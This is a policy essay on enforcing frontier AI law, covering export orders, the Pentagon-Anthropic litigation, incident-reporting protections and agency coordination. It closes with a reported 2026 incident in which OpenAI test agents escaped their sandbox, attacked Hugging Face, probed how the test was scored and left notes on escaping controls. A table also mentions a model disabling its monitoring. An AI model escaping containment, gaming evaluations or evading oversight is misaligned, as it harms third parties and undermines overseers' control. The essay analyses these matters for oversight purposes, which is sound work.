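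The order gave the government far more leverage than a late-report penalty would have. If the two models earned, say, $10 million a day, 18 days offline would have cost Anthropic $180 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The order led to useful commitments, but they apply to only one company, and officials negotiated them in private. It was also a poor fit for the danger, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well as a foreign one.

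The government treated other developers differently. It reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on models with similar hacking abilities, but it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A few months earlier, the Pentagon had used a different power against Anthropic in a dispute over safeguards. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to provide AI to the military, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

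The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company to agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth went further and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

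The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while section 4713 of title 41 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one.

Anthropic won under the first statute. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, written after two of the three measures had been taken. During the case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views, although the Pentagon was free to choose another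 supplier.

Anthropic lost under the second statute on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It did not question the company's good intentions, but the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive, attributing the exclusion to the contract dispute.

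The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the verbs around it do. Her reading seems more natural. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that on the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

As a result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the wider federal ban is no longer in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

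The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government should decide how its army fights. That argument supports changing suppliers, but it hardly supports a ban on unrelated business. The case also shows that a defence department may use its buying power to seek weaker safeguards. The Pentagon didn't get them, perhaps because the contract mattered little to a company that investors reportedly valued at more than $900 billion, but a smaller developer might have given in.

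### Testers that cannot punish

CAISI and the AI Security Institute are gentler with developers and cannot make them hand over a model, repair it or delay its release. The American and British governments set up the institutes in 2023 with "safety" in their names and renamed them in 2025. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that does not regulate companies. The British institute is part of the department for science and technology.

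This probably makes developers more willing to let the institutes test their models, because an engineer can show a tester a half-finished safeguard without worrying about a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude before its release. Anthropic says the US government and the British institute also tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

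But developers can also refuse testing or give testers too little time. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the British institute access to their models before release, months after agreeing to this in principle. A tester that relies on invitations also has a reason to avoid criticising developers in public. If it finds a serious flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, it can only warn other officials or publish what it found.

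The Fable order may make developers more guarded, because CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department. There is no public evidence that CAISI's tests led to the order, but a developer's lawyers might now ask whether a jailbreak the company shows to CAISI could become the basis for an export ban. A written rule about what testers may pass to enforcers would help. But the threat of a ban could also make a reluctant company cooperate. Lutnick said that his department worked closely with Anthropic in the two weeks after the order, when the company badly needed the department's approval.

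### China's joint enforcement

In China a civilian regulator works alongside the security services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees and censors the internet, issued the country's main rules on generative AI in 2023 with six other bodies, including the police ministry. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the service, require the company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works, and order it to suspend the service.

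China's treatment of the ride-hailing company Didi shows how quickly these bodies can act together. In July 2021, four days after Didi listed in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its main app. Officials from seven bodies, including the police and state-security ministries, then moved into its offices for a cybersecurity review. A year later the regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion and fined two of its executives. The app did not return to the stores until January 2023.

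This arrangement solves several problems that American enforcers have. The regulator doesn't need to go to court for documents, and the ministries that know about foreign spies take part in its inspections. But companies are unlikely to get an independent judge to overturn a decision. The AI rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the same inspection can serve both safety and censorship. And the rules don't apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they may not cover some of the most dangerous systems.

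### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has tried giving one security-minded agency control of a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, mainly to build nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear power plants and told the commission to encourage the new industry and keep it safe.

The commission knew more about reactors than anyone else in government, but its two goals conflicted. In 1965 its experts estimated that a severe accident could kill 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the study, and the papers came out only in 1973. At hearings in 1972, some of its scientists said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work and that their superiors had discouraged them from raising the problem. Congress split up the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate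 agency took over research and weapons.

The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that, even after the split, the new regulator sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and kept its habits. The comparison with AI is imperfect because that agency had a duty to promote a civilian industry, while the Pentagon mainly wants capable models for itself. But officials under pressure to stay ahead of China have a similar reason to play down bad news.

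### Whether civilian bodies could do the job

Supporters of security agencies are only partly right that civilian bodies can't see the gravest threats. Foreign spies can be hard for a civilian body to detect, but this isn't inevitable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator, gives staff security clearances, uses intelligence to decide what kind of attack a power plant must withstand, and tests the guards with mock assaults. A civilian AI regulator could work similarly if intelligence agencies agreed to share what they know. Other grave threats don't involve foreigners. If a model is deceiving its developer during an internal test, the evidence is in the developer's logs, and a good inspector is more likely to find it than a spy is.

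They also claim that only security agencies can stop a dangerous model in time. The Commerce Department is so far the only American body that has forced a developer to withdraw a model, but it could act quickly because of its legal powers. New York's financial regulator did not have to go to court before it stopped Paxos from issuing a digital currency, and legislators could give a civilian AI regulator a similar power. The proposed FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power, but until some law of this kind takes effect, a federal official who needs to halt a model within hours may have little choice but to stretch export law.

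Security agencies are hard to hold to account when they get such a decision wrong. The public could read the Fable letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Courts sometimes intervene, and Lin's ruling exposed how little evidence the Pentagon had, but it came six months after the ban. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court accepted Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court gave more weight to the risk of interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

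The mission to win a race with China is the deeper problem. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make it easier to deal with AI's dangers. Preventing the theft of model weights serves both this mission and safety, because a stolen model helps a rival and may also be dangerous. The two conflict when a safety test would delay an American model by three months. An agency that has to keep America ahead would find it hard to order that delay, and if its reasons were secret, nobody outside would know that it had considered one.

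The case for security agencies is therefore strongest in protecting model weights, warning developers about foreign attackers and testing for weapons capabilities. Their powers to halt a model need more limits. Rozenshtein argues that if the US government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism.

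## Dividing the work among several bodies

Several public bodies will usually work on the same AI incident, because none of them has every power needed for enforcement. They can easily interfere with each other's work. For example, a company that fears prosecution may stop reporting, and a regulator that secretly works for prosecutors can lead a court to throw out the prosecutors' evidence. Other fields have developed rules for these conflicts, though most of those rules would need changes for frontier AI.

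### Protecting reports from punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington after a misunderstanding about how low it could fly, and all 92 people on board died. United Airlines had already told the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, that similar instructions confused its own crews, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months. A pilots' union said that the FAA could not also receive the reports because it punishes pilots. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in April 1976 and received 94,302 reports in 2017. The FAA also offered pilots strong protection from penalties, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from moving the programme to NASA.

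FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot, keeps no copy of it, and removes identifying details from the rest. The FAA can't use the report for enforcement. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot:

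- broke the rule inadvertently;
- sent NASA a report within 10 days;
- has had no violation in the previous five years.

None of this protection applies to crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, both with the names attached.

Anonymity would work less well for AI developers than for pilots, because there are only five to ten frontier developers and a useful description of an incident would often reveal whose model it was. A law could instead restrict what the state does with a report. Congress did this in a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the text on GovInfo, governments generally can't take enforcement action using information they obtained solely from such a report,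 though they can use the same facts if they find them elsewhere. A company that doesn't report loses much of this protection, because CISA can subpoena it and pass its answers to prosecutors. In February 2026 CISA was still working on the rule that would put the reporting duty into effect, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog.

European aviation law also protects people who make compulsory reports, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents. A frontier law could treat reports roughly as follows:

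| What the developer reports | Possible treatment |
| --- | --- |
| A model disabled its monitoring in a test, and engineers stopped it before it caused harm | Full protection |
| An outsider stole model weights | Protection for the report, but the police and security agencies receive it at once |
| Agents broke into another company's servers without anyone intending it | Lower penalties for a prompt report, but a full investigation |
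| Staff knew that agents were attacking a real company and let them continue | No protection |
| The report itself is deliberately false | No protection |

The break-in is the closest equivalent to an aviation accident. The safety board investigates accidents to find their causes and can't fine anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators. This would probably make engineers more candid about what went wrong, but victims would still need someone else to hold the developer responsible.

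Protecting companies could also lead a developer to file a report after every foreseeable failure because that is cheaper than fixing its security, a risk that mostly does not arise with pilots. The FAA's five-year condition limits this, but it might be too strict for a company that runs thousands of tests a year. A legislature could instead withdraw protection when the same kind of failure happens again and the developer has not made the repairs it promised.

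Under a March 2026 policy, federal prosecutors will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances, as Manatt's *DOJ's First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains. The policy covers crimes, which the aviation scheme excludes, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, has proposed a private exchange for reports of AI security incidents, which a pilot compares with the aviation system in CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?* Such an exchange could spread lessons quickly, but it would offer companies even less certainty than the federal policy because only a government can waive its own penalties.

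### When a regulator's evidence reaches a prosecutor

If a report or inspection reveals a possible crime, American courts generally allow civil and criminal investigations to proceed at the same time. The leading case is *United States v. Kordel* (1970). Federal officials had started a civil case to seize two products of Detroit Vital Foods, and they sent the company written questions. They then notified the company that they were also considering a criminal case. A company officer answered the questions, and prosecutors later won convictions against him and the company's president.

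The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The officer could have refused to answer questions that might incriminate him, and the Court did not want to make the government choose between protecting the public quickly and prosecuting later. But it suggested that the result might differ if officials had brought the civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, or had not told the defendant that they were considering one.

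*United States v. Stringer* (2008) concerned how much officials have to disclose about their work with prosecutors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating executives of an infrared-camera company while working closely with federal prosecutors in Oregon. When a defence lawyer asked whether prosecutors were involved, SEC staff declined to say. A trial judge dismissed the charges because he thought the government had used deceit. An appeals court reversed him because the SEC's standard form had warned that the agency might share evidence with prosecutors, its civil investigation was genuine, and its staff had avoided the question without lying.

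A judge in Alabama reached the opposite result in 2005, in the case of Richard Scrushy, head of the hospital company HealthSouth. Without his knowledge, prosecutors had influenced where the SEC questioned him and which subjects it avoided. The judge excluded his testimony and dismissed the perjury charges based on it.

An AI regulator could keep asking for logs after it began to suspect a crime, as long as it needed them to make the model safe. It should choose its own questions and warn companies in writing that it may share their answers with prosecutors. That warning would discourage candour, which is a good reason to keep protected reports separate from inspections. An engineer could then describe a near miss through the protected channel, while the company answered formal demands with the warning in mind.

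Prosecutors can't pass evidence back to regulators so easily. Federal rules keep grand jury proceedings secret, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that even the Justice Department's civil lawyers need a court order to see grand jury material for a civil case. An AI regulator could still demand the original logs from the developer, but it might not learn what the engineers told the grand jury about them. If prosecutors learned from the testimony that a model was still dangerous, they would have to ask a judge for permission to share the testimony. Congress could solve this with a narrow exception to the secrecy rules for urgent risks to life.

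### Who leads the investigation

Even when two bodies can share evidence, someone has to decide who interviews witnesses and who controls the scene. In England and Wales, the police, prosecutors and safety regulators follow a written protocol for deaths at work. The police lead at first if someone may have committed manslaughter or another serious crime. The regulator, usually the Health and Safety Executive, assists them and investigates safety offences. If the police and prosecutors conclude that the evidence won't support a serious charge, the regulator takes over and can still prosecute the employer under safety law. If it later finds evidence of manslaughter, it refers the case back to the police.

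This prevents a minor safety charge from interfering with a manslaughter case. An HSE inspector doesn't have to wait for the police before dealing with the danger that caused the death, because inspectors have a separate statutory power to prohibit a dangerous activity immediately.

But having the police lead an investigation can delay punishment. The police opened a criminal investigation after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in June 2017, and eight years later prosecutors had not charged anyone with causing the deaths. The case was unusually complicated, and detectives also had to take account of a long public inquiry. It may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary workplace accidents, but it probably gives some idea of how long a criminal investigation of a frontier developer could take.

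A technical regulator should probably lead most AI investigations at first, because there is rarely early evidence that someone intended a crime. If someone had deleted records or lied, prosecutors could take over the investigation of the concealment. Digital evidence is easier to share than physical evidence, because investigators can make exact copies of the logs and examine them at the same time. Conflict is more likely while an attack continues, since shutting down AI agents could erase data that a prosecutor needs. The technical regulator should decide in that case, because stopping the attack matters more than a perfect criminal case.

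The Justice Department has no such agreement with a technical regulator, but it has begun to coordinate its own lawyers. In a memorandum dated 13 October 2026, it created a Super Intelligence Task Force to organize its AI cases and sort out overlapping investigations. The task force is also the department's main contact with the president's Super Intelligence Force. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. They can skip this in an emergency. The memorandum does not give the department any authority over state investigators.

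The task force may also influence safety standards. On 3 December the US Department of Justice announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use advanced AI. In the department's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), one of the task force's co-chairs recommended limiting what AI agents may do, monitoring them in real time and welcoming independent tests. The advice is sensible, but a technical regulator would be better placed to write the detailed standard and certify whether a company met it. Prosecutors could then consider the regulator's finding when deciding whether to bring charges.

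### Secret evidence in court

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message suggesting that foreign hackers control part of a developer's network. A civilian regulator orders the developer to take its best model offline, and the developer asks a court to cancel the order. The judge needs evidence, but revealing the message could expose the interception.

American judges can sometimes read classified evidence in private, but the company involved still has some rights. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before taking its property. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still consider whether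 the procedure was fair.

A developer that received an order like the Fable letter could try the same argument, despite the limits on court review of export controls. The argument might fail if the judge thought restricting exports was different from taking property, or that the government had to act before it could hold a hearing. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring an unclassified summary with the order and a hearing within a few days.

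Britain gives the excluded party more help. In many cases with secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the material and challenges it on the excluded party's behalf. After seeing it, special advocates generally need permission to discuss the case with that party. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because without that party's help a lawyer may not notice that an agency has misread a model's logs. A court would need to appoint a security-cleared engineer as well.

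The intelligence is usually better used as a lead. The agency could tell a few cleared staff at the regulator which part of the network to inspect, and those staff could look for signs of the intrusion in the developer's own records. The order would then rest on evidence that the company could see and dispute. The government has already had some success with open evidence. In January 2025 the Supreme Court relied only on the public record when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, though the government had also given the courts classified material.

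This method fails when the hackers have left no trace that the inspectors can find. The regulator then has to choose between an order based on secret evidence and no order at all. A short-term order seems reasonable, since it gives investigators a chance to find evidence they can show the company.

### Federal and state enforcers

A developer may also have to report the same incident to several governments. California and New York try to reduce the duplication by letting developers follow a designated federal reporting rule instead. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that in New York the federal rule can be a law, a regulation or merely a guidance document. Neither state seems to have designated one yet.

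CISA's planned rule, an obvious candidate, would be a poor substitute for reporting to California. It concerns cyber incidents, so it probably would not cover a model that deceived its developer during a test. Designating it could also weaken the protection for reports. The ban on using reports to CISA for enforcement doesn't apply to a government that expressly accepts them in place of its own. If a developer reported to CISA to satisfy California, California could therefore be free to use the report against it.

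While the states were leaving room for a federal rule, President Trump was trying to remove their AI laws. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department was supposed to identify such laws by 11 March and refer them to the task force, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports.

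The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal. But neither an executive order nor a task force can cancel a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that earlier national standards for airlines and car emissions came from Congress.

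By early December the department had apparently not sued over any of the three state frontier laws. Its main case challenged a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, education and health care. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law itself required discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It is unclear whether the task force handled the case, since the department's announcement did not mention the task force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*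 (2026).

A suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act would be harder to win on the grounds in the memo. There is no comparable federal frontier law for them to conflict with, and the argument about interstate commerce has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's welfare standards for pork even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. A free-speech claim might do better. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. A developer could compare that requirement to having to publish its views on catastrophic risk, though a confidential incident report looks more like an ordinary safety filing.

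The campaign can still influence states without winning in court. In May, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law, so they probably had other doubts about it. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law. In September, nearly half of the country's attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately without preempting the states (Steele 2026, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*).

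The dispute also makes federal-state cooperation harder. The new Super Intelligence Task Force has absorbed the January task force, including its staff and open matters. A state attorney general who wants federal help with an investigation may therefore have to ask the same unit that could sue to overturn the state's law. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the memorandum's instruction that the unit advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Using separate teams for investigations and for suits against states, with a written rule against using a state's referral in a suit against its law, would at least reduce the problem.

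### One authority or several

A legislature can give one body exclusive authority, as the EU has done with the European Commission. This makes clear which body the company should contact and the public should hold responsible. A legislature can also let several bodies enforce the same duty independently, as American antitrust law does. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) divided up their AI inquiries, with the department taking Nvidia and the FTC taking OpenAI and Microsoft. A third arrangement gives one body the lead but requires it to refer certain cases to others, as Britain's protocol does.

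Overlapping authority can be wasteful. If five bodies investigate one escape, the engineers who should be fixing the sandbox may spend their time answering similar questions. One enforcer may order a company to preserve a server unchanged while another orders the company to patch it. The total penalty can also become excessive, because each body tends to set its own with little regard for the others. Since 2018, Justice Department policy has directed prosecutors to consider the penalties other authorities are already imposing for the same misconduct, but it doesn't bind other enforcers.

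The Wells Fargo case shows why a second enforcer can be worth this expense. The bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorized. Its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had examiners assigned to the bank and knew in 2010 of about 700 complaints related to sales pressure, but did not follow them up properly. The Los Angeles Times reported on the problem in 2013. The Los Angeles city attorney, who had far less access to the bank, sued in 2015, before the Comptroller's office had acted publicly. The following year, the bank paid $185 million to settle with the city and county, the Comptroller's office and a federal consumer agency.

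The value of a second body depends largely on where it gets its information. Suppose an enforcer learns of half of all violations and acts on 60 percent of those, so it deals with 30 percent of all violations. If a second, equally good enforcer relies on the same reports, the two deal with 42 percent, because neither can act on a violation that nobody reported. If the second has its own independent sources, such as whistleblowers or audits, they deal with 51 percent. Legislators who want protection against a passive or captured regulator should therefore give the second body its own way of learning about violations.

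A lead body with referral duties seems to keep most of the benefits of both arrangements, if the duties are specific. New York's financial regulator only has to consider passing an incident report to the attorney general. A stricter rule would require it to refer any suspected false statement within, say, 10 days, and require the attorney general to reply in writing within 60. Without such a rule, a case could stall while each office assumes the other is handling it.

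The second body should also be able to act when the lead body doesn't. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens can generally sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently prosecuting a case in court. A similar rule for frontier developers would let a federal regulator take the lead but allow a state attorney general to sue if the regulator did nothing. Courts would have to decide what counts as diligent, and a captured agency might file a weak case just to keep the state out. But it would have to file that case in public, and the state could ask a judge to consider how weak it was.

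## The Hugging Face breach: one incident before several enforcers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. The breach is a good test of the existing enforcers because the basic facts were public within ten days, OpenAI admitted them, and officials in several places wanted to act. Nearly five months later, no court or agency seems to have decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

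### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks and was relying on an isolated environment to contain them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face over the internet. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

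Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its test was probably the source, and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI first thought the agents had been looking for the answers to the test, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Neither explanation involves an employee who wanted to attack another company, so a hacking charge would be hard to prove.

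OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That admission could matter a lot in court, but it doesn't settle whether the monitoring was poor enough to break a law.

### How officials responded

| Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
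| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 26 August | 46 | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports |
| By 6 September | 57 | California's attorney general opens a formal investigation |
| By 11 September | 62 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry |
| 29 September | 80 | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 9 October | 90 | The European Commission convenes its scientific panel |
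| 16 November | 128 | California sues OpenAI |

California had an advantage over the other enforcers because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025 when he cleared the company's restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes security commitments in that agreement, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta said his office had been involved with the incident from the start. Even so, he took about eight weeks to open a formal investigation and another three to serve the subpoena.

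Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of states in writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand that the company preserve its records of the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* counts 15 states in the coalition, although Forkast lists Iowa and 15 others. All of them have Republican attorneys general, while Bonta is a Democrat, so concern about the breach crosses party lines. The evidence the states wanted included any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's controls, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

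Such a letter makes it hard for a company to claim later that it didn't expect a lawsuit, even though it is not a court order. If the company then destroys digital records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were damaging. A preservation letter takes a state almost no effort and is especially useful for agents' logs, which can be very large and which a company might otherwise delete routinely. But it doesn't entitle the states to see the records. Alabama, which also signed the letter, has gone further and issued a subpoena.

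Hawley's inquiry could make OpenAI's executives answer questions in public, but a Senate committee cannot fine a company or order it to change its tests. Mission Local reported that members of Congress who demanded important records had little success. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry, and the FBI's director had indicated that his bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes.

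Private enforcement started before California's suit. A public-interest legal non-profit sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, arguing that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If the non-profit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, it will have to show that it lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

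### Florida's request for outside oversight

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought the most drastic remedy. He asked a court to bar OpenAI temporarily from developing frontier models unless an outside party oversaw the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The lawsuit would give OpenAI an outside inspector, although no Florida law requires frontier developers to have one.

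Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the state will probably win, the harm would be irreparable, money would not be an adequate remedy and the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June, before the breach, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, which the Florida Attorney General can enforce. If he relies on that suit for the injunction, he will have to explain why its allegations about OpenAI's conduct before July justify restricting the development of new models.

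The judge would also have to choose the overseer and decide what it could see and when it could stop a test. The judge would have to settle those terms quickly, probably after hearing mainly from the two sides, whereas a legislature could set them after hearings and apply them to every developer. The best argument for Florida's approach is that mandatory audits in Illinois don't start until 2028, and OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company.

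### What California has to prove

Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties that the state may identify later. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

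The allegation of deception is probably the easiest to prove. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant to lie. He can compare the company's public statements with its monitoring records, and its admission about monitoring should help him.

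He also alleges that the tests themselves were unfair. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes the state's theory that OpenAI ran dangerous models in a flawed testing environment and that the breach was "entirely foreseeable". California courts have defined unfairness in several ways, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI could reply that measuring a model's hacking ability is a safety precaution, and that leaving the filters on would have hidden what the models could do. That is a good defence of running the test but a poor one of weak containment, because OpenAI could have run the same test in a more secure environment.

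The nuisance claim looks harder. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and Hugging Face is one company, so the state also relies on other incidents, on disruption to organizations and services in California, and on the danger of attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. A court can stop a nuisance before it causes harm, but it will want evidence that the harm is likely, and breaking into a software platform is only indirect evidence that an agent could shut down a power grid.

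Bonta has a better argument that OpenAI knew about the danger. He notes in his complaint that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But a general warning doesn't show that anyone knew this testing environment was weak.

### More than 80 losses of control

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's report on the complaint, *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

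Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, and his office calls them "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA. This wording makes the other incidents sound more like the Hugging Face attack than the evidence justifies. International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could mean that an agent broke into a database, or perhaps only that it kept working after an instruction to stop. Outsiders can't tell how many were serious without descriptions of each incident.

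Bonta learned the number from OpenAI, which also complicates his complaint that the company obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Bonta's office replies that the company has not answered its detailed questions. Both could be right, because a company can give several briefings and still withhold the logs that investigators need.

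### What a judge could order

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each of the two named companies would owe at most $200,000. If it instead counted one violation for each customer who received a misleading assurance, and there were 200,000 such customers, each company would owe at most $500 million. Judges have used both methods in consumer cases, so the evidence about deception could lead to much larger penalties than the evidence about the tests.

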